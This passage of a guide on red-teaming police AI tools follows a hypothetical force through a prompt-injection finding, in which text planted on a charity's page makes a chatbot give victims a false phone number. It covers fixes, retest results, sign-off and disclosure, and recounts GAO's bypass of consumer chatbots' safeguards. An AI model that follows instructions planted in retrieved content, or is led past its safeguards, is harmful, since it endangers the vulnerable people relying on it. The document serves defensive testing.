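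The testers first rated the charity finding high because they had imagined a fraudster who wanted money. The charity's volunteer then pointed out that a violent former partner could plant his own number, and a victim might tell him where she was staying. The team changed the rating to critical. Testers can easily rate a finding with only the original attacker in mind, so they should ask who else would want the same result.

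How many people are exposed also matters. If 30 people a week ask the chatbot about support, about 17 a week would receive the number until somebody noticed.

### An owner, and a temporary stop

The charity runs the page, the supplier runs the software that copies it, and the force chose to include it, so each could reasonably wait for one of the others to act. Marlshire therefore makes the chatbot's product manager responsible for the finding until it closes, although she can delegate parts of the work. In the College of Policing's *Appendix 2*, a list of suggested roles, whoever runs the project sets the monitoring requirements and then hands over to a product manager. A force that follows this advice will already have a product manager who can take responsibility for findings.

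That afternoon, without waiting for a proper repair, the manager removes all 40 partner pages from the live tool's search and puts a fixed link to the charity beside the chat box. This makes the chatbot less useful, but nobody can use a partner's page to mislead a victim.

She also has to find out whether anyone has already exploited the weakness, because the live tool had the same fault as the copy the testers attacked. A program searches 12 months of stored chats for phone numbers and links that the force never approved. If it finds a planted number, the force has a real incident and must try to warn the people who received it, which may be impossible if they never gave their names.

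This search depends on complete logs. In one exercise on an ordinary computer network, the red team from CISA, the US government's civilian cyber-security agency, left the system logs in place so that the defenders could trace the full extent of the break-in.

### What each kind of fix changes

Marlshire considers seven fixes. The system prompt in the table is the set of standing instructions that the developers give the model.

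| Fix | What it would mean for Ask Marlshire | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a permission | The model can only choose from contact cards that the force has written | It chooses the wrong card |
| Separate or filter untrusted content | Staff approve every change to a partner's page before the tool can search it | A tired reader misses the change |
| Add a guardrail | Software blocks any reply with an unapproved number or link | It misses a number in words, or blocks a good reply |
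| Alter the system prompt | A new line tells the model to ignore instructions in partner pages | A reworded attack works |
| Require human approval | An operator checks each reply about victim support | Replies wait overnight, or the operator stops reading them |
| Keep better logs | The log shows which page supplied each number | The victim has already rung it |
| Switch the feature off | The chatbot gives no answers about support | People look for help somewhere less reliable |

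The harm from a prompt injection depends on whether the model follows the hostile instructions and on what the surrounding software then lets it do. A better system prompt makes the model less likely to follow them. Removing a permission limits what the model can do if it follows them anyway, and ordinary code enforces that limit whatever the model writes.

With the contact cards, the model reads the partner pages to decide which card fits the question, so text planted there may still control its choice. But the software prints each card from the force's own list and discards anything else the model writes from those pages. A successful attacker could send a victim to a genuine but wrong service, but could not insert a phone number. Similarly, a hidden instruction can't make a case-file agent email a witness's address to a suspect if the agent has no means of sending anything outside the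 force.

The eWeek article *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* offers a comparison from ordinary network security. Within 20 minutes, one organisation had isolated all three computers that the testers first compromised. The testers then resumed on the assumption that an intruder was already inside, and found that excessive permissions in the organisation's account and cloud settings gave them routes to privileged systems despite the quick detection.

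The supplier can change the system prompt in minutes, but the model may not always follow the new instruction, and the supplier will probably test it only against the attack that led to it. A model that now ignores one planted sentence may still follow another that presents the same request as a correction or a notice to readers. CISA's testers avoided a similar problem when they recommended ways to detect intruders by their behaviour, whatever tool the intruders used. Marlshire could likewise raise an alarm whenever an unapproved number appears, regardless of the text that caused it.

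Human approval suits actions that are rare and serious. Approving 30 replies a week is feasible, but people asking for help at night would have to wait for an answer. Approving changes to 40 partner pages is easier, because most pages stay the same for weeks and nobody is waiting.

### Retesting with attacks the supplier has not seen

The supplier builds three of the fixes as separate versions, and the team tests each one by repeating the original attack 50 times and trying 60 new variants once each. A tester wrote half of the variants before the repair, without showing them to the supplier, and the other half after studying the repair, as a determined attacker would.

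The team also asks 200 legitimate questions, 40 of them about victim support, to measure over-refusal. The team counts a question as failed if the tool refuses it or gives no useful answer.

| Version | Original attack succeeded (of 50) | New variants succeeded (of 60) | Legitimate questions failed (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 1.4, before any fix | 29 | 33 | 4 |
| New line in the system prompt | 0 | 14 | 6 |
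| Guardrail on numbers and links | 0 | 2 | 26 |
| Contact cards | 0 | 0 | 11 |

If the team had repeated only the original attack, all three fixes would have looked perfect. The new line in the system prompt failed against 14 variants, ten of which the tester wrote after reading the line.

The guardrail stopped nearly every attack, but the failure rate for legitimate questions rose from 2% to 13%. If the chatbot receives 1,000 legitimate questions a week, that is 110 more failures every week, whether or not anyone attacks it. Eighteen of the 26 failures were among the 40 questions about victim support, a failure rate of 45% for that subject. Many genuine replies about victim support contain a local phone number that nobody had added to the approved list.

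A single accuracy score would hide both kinds of error. If 5 in every 1,000 replies contain a planted number, a guardrail that never blocks anything is right about 99.5% of replies. For this reason, the College of Policing tells forces to use precision and recall instead of accuracy to judge classification tools that look for rare events.

With the contact cards in place, none of the 60 variants produced an unapproved contact number, although 11 made the model choose the wrong card. By the 3/n rule, zero successful attacks in 60 attempts would normally be consistent with a success rate of up to 5%. The team has stronger evidence here because it can read the code and confirm that only the force's list supplies the text. Attackers now have a reason to target the list itself, so the testers check who can edit it.

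The team then reruns all 40 original scenarios as a regression test and finds that the repair for one critical finding has created another. A user who describes immediate danger and asks for the charity now gets the charity's card with no mention of 999. The supplier moves the emergency check ahead of the cards, and the team runs everything again.

### Sign-off and the risk that remains

Under the College of Policing's guidance, a force submits its test results to its ethics body for scrutiny before deciding whether to deploy the tool. The force's head of information security and the chief constable must both sign off a decision to deploy.

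College of Policing guidance gives the decision at an earlier stage to the project lead, with input from the data protection officer and the senior officer responsible for information risk. They have to ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks and whether there is a clear plan to reduce any harm. The College also says forces should document all their decisions and, before deploying any AI, tell the office of the police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force.

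The College of Policing's *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* states that the guidance introduces no new obligations. But the College's *Guidance on the continuous monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) and evolving technologies* makes chief constables accountable for the safety and integrity of the technologies they buy and authorise, so a chief constable who approves a tool without asking about its failures is still accountable for them.

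The main residual risk for Ask Marlshire is that someone who can edit a partner's page may make the chatbot show the wrong card. The manager records this with the test results, the likely harm and a date six months away when acceptance of the risk expires. She also lists the changes that would end the acceptance early, such as a new model or access to crime records. The chief constable accepts the risk because a victim who rings the wrong service will still reach someone honest who can redirect her.

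The supplier also proposes to restore free-text answers from partner pages, with the new line in the system prompt as the only protection. The head of information security rejects this after seeing the 14 successful variants. A summary with the line "all critical findings closed" would have been enough to get both proposals approved, so the people who sign off should see the retest table itself.

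Sign-off can be slow, so it shouldn't be required to contain a problem. Marlshire lets the product manager remove a feature on her own but requires both signatures to restore it.

### When only the supplier can repair the model

The tendency to follow instructions in a retrieved page comes from the model, which Marlshire can't retrain. The chatbot's supplier may not be able to either, if it buys the model from another company. The College of Policing acknowledges that a force may similarly have few options for dealing with a biased tool if the product is off the shelf and the force can't access the code.

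The force still controls much of what surrounds the model. It can remove the model's access to documents and accounts, limit the actions it can take, require a member of staff to review its output before any decision, or stop using the tool for sensitive subjects. The force may also be able to stay on an older version that passed its tests, though that version would lack later fixes.

A police force has more influence over fixes if it planned for them in the contract. The College of Policing's *Selecting and working with suppliers* advises forces to decide which risks they should own and which the supplier should. It also suggests short rolling contracts and tools that don't depend on one supplier, so that a force can leave. The College suggests asking how a supplier controls versions and what real-time monitoring and response it will provide. Marlshire would add repair deadlines based on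 severity. A force that leaves must test the replacement from the beginning, however, and the replacement may run on the same model.

Marlshire sends the supplier the complete log, including the working attack, through a secure channel on the day it confirms the finding. People who find software flaws commonly give the supplier a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing the details. Some researchers have proposed a standard report for flaws in AI systems. A useful report would include the product and model version, steps to reproduce the failure, how many attempts were made and how many succeeded, the severity, any sign of real misuse, and other products that might be affected.

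The contract should let a police force warn other customers about weaknesses it finds, since the supplier may prefer to repair the product quietly. This is especially important in policing because three forces already use versions of the chatbot Bobbi, and a weakness that one of them finds might exist in the others.

### Who needs to know what

Different people need different parts of the finding.

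| Recipient | What Marlshire tells them | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chief constable and head of information security | Severity, exposure, retest results and residual risk | The same day, and again at sign-off |
| Supplier | The full log and the working attack | The same day |
| The charity | How someone could misuse its page, and what to check | The same day |
| National Cyber Security Centre | How the attack works and what it reached, if someone has used it on the live tool | As soon as the force suspects it |
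| Data-protection regulator | Whose data the tool exposed, and what the force is doing about it | Within 72 hours of learning of a reportable breach |
| Prosecutors, and the defence through them | Affected cases, tool versions and surviving drafts | Before the next decision in each case |
| The public | The type of failure, the counts, the repair and the residual risk | Once publication no longer puts users at risk |

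The 72-hour limit comes from UK data-protection law, which exempts breaches that are unlikely to put people's rights at risk. Marlshire's testers used an isolated copy and fictional people, so they have no breach to report. If the search of stored chats showed that a real user had seen another person's conversation, the force would have to assess the breach at once, probably before anyone had repaired the fault.

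Prosecutors in England and Wales have a separate duty to give the defence any material that might reasonably be capable of undermining the prosecution case or helping the accused. A known fault in the tool that drafted a key statement could easily meet that test. Ask Marlshire seldom handles evidence, but it does fill in parts of crime-report forms. If a red team found that it added allegations to those forms, the force would need to list every report the tool had helped to write and check each one against the stored chat. That check is impossible with a tool like Draft One that doesn't keep its drafts.

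The defence may need to know that the fault exists, which versions had it and whether it could have affected the statement. It will need the exact text of an attack less often. If it does, a judge can decide how much to disclose.

The European Union's AI Act adds a duty to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental-rights law. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system normally has at most 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A police force that uses the system must inform the provider of an incident, but doesn't have to hand over sensitive operational data. The high-risk rules for law enforcement have been postponed to 2 December 2027, so the duty will probably have little effect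 on police tools before then.

Police forces in England and Wales are outside this law. Even in the EU, the duty covers only incidents that have already happened. Article 73 does not require a red team to report a dangerous weakness found before it harms anyone, so the public may never hear about the most useful findings.

### Transparency records and the promised police register

Britain's main public form for reporting findings is the algorithmic transparency record, which the College of Policing advises forces to complete for their tools. The Government Digital Service's record for GOV.UK Chat is a reasonable example to follow. It gives the job title of the senior person responsible, the supplier, the exact model version, and the dates of the data-protection and security assessments. It also lists jailbreaking and inaccurate answers as separate risks, and the Service acknowledges there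 that both remain.

The record would be more useful with figures. The Government Digital Service writes that the chatbot's accuracy was "beating industry standards", but gives neither the accuracy nor the standard. Records also go out of date. The October 2025 version describes a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, but the chatbot has since opened to everyone with the app. A police force should update its record whenever it changes the model or what the tool can read or do.

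PoliceAI has promised a public register of how forces use AI. The Police Professional article *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026) reported in June that the first version should appear in the autumn. The Northumbria University team that counted 70 tools in criminal justice wants transparency and public registries to be mandatory. PoliceAI has £75 million from the Home Office over three years, which is enough to run a register, but a voluntary one would depend on what forces choose to send.

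The Home Office's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet* calls for clarity about who is accountable for an AI tool's performance, so the register should at least give that person's job title. It could also state when the tool last had an adversarial test, who ran it, and whether any critical or high-severity findings remain open. This information would be of little use to an attacker, and it would let journalists see at once which forces had never tested their tools.

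### What GAO published and what it withheld

A November 2026 US audit shows how much a public body can disclose about dangerous findings. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. These are consumer chatbots, so the results don't measure the safety of any police tool.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that two of the platforms produced information for an attack with explosives, and the other two produced information for attacks on the electrical grid. In each case, this took less than 12 hours. The investigators triggered safeguards every time, such as refusals and account suspensions, but got past them with common techniques. They checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

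GAO labelled the results Platform A to Platform D, so readers can't match a result to a company. It also withheld the prompts and bypass techniques because others might reuse them, according to the IBTimes UK article *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for technology and cyber-security audits, described "rigorous internal debate" about the decision to publish in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. He thought staying quiet would be like "putting your head in the sand".

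In its reply to Anthropic, GAO agreed that its tests covered only one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance, and should not be used to compare platforms. The MeriTalk article *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) explains that GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. Each platform therefore faced only one kind of attack, and naming the platforms would have invited a ranking that the tests couldn't support.

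GAO also printed the companies' letters, which contain some good objections. Anthropic pointed out that GAO had no baseline without a chatbot, according to the FedScoop article *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Without that baseline, GAO couldn't measure how much the chatbots had helped. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but told Anthropic that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope.

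This makes one of GAO's more striking claims hard to assess. GAO acknowledged that the details were not novel, but wrote that the platforms had completed in hours plans that could have taken weeks or months (quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*, 2026). That may well be true, but the comparison is an estimate, because GAO didn't time anyone doing the same work with a search engine.

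OpenAI objected that the report didn't always separate what ChatGPT had written from what the investigators had added. MeriTalk confirms that the investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. A police red team can avoid this argument by recording the tool's output separately from what the tester adds, which would also help a court.

The companies and GAO also counted different things. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them or offered safer alternatives. GAO did not verify the rerun. According to FedScoop, OpenAI considered three of the original responses to have broken its policies. If those three were among the 325, the failure rate was under 1% per response. GAO still obtained the information it was looking for. Both results can be correct, and a report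 should give the failure rate and say whether testers obtained the information, because an attacker needs only the few responses that help.

### How much to keep secret

There is a strong argument for withholding the text of attacks, because a prompt that works on one product often works on others, and some customers will still be using the old version of a product months after the supplier fixes it. Most readers also learn little from the exact wording.

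But secrecy also makes bad testing harder to detect. Chouldechova and colleagues had to read the prompts from an earlier study to show that some supposedly harmful ones were harmless. Nobody outside GAO and the companies can check GAO's prompts this way, so readers have to trust GAO's judgment of what it requested in its prompts and how useful the replies were.

Keeping details from the developer is harder to justify. Anthropic asked GAO for more information to reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Anthropic also said it couldn't verify the results, according to Mediafax's *Avertisment în SUA* (2026). OpenAI evidently had enough detail to rerun the requests. GAO may have had a good reason for the difference, but a developer can't easily confirm that it has fixed a failure it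 can't reproduce.

A police force has less reason than GAO to withhold the product's name, because it chose the tool, tested it repeatedly and uses it on people who can't go to another force. Residents need to know which tool and version failed and how often, even if they never see the planted text.

A police force could give its full red-team log to an independent body, such as the AI Security Institute or the inspectorate of constabulary, which would compare it with the public summary and state whether the summary was fair. The reviewers would need the right skills and the freedom to publish an unfavourable answer. This would take longer than publishing only the force's own account, but it would give readers more than the force's word to rely on without publishing a working attack.

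Marlshire publishes a one-page report once the supplier has repaired the chatbot and warned its other customers. The report explains that testers altered a copy of a partner's page and that the chatbot gave out a false number in 29 of 50 conversations. It includes the retest table, the supplier's reply and the risk that the chief constable accepted, but not the planted text or the charity's name. It also states that nobody tested an attack by a foreign state through the supplier.
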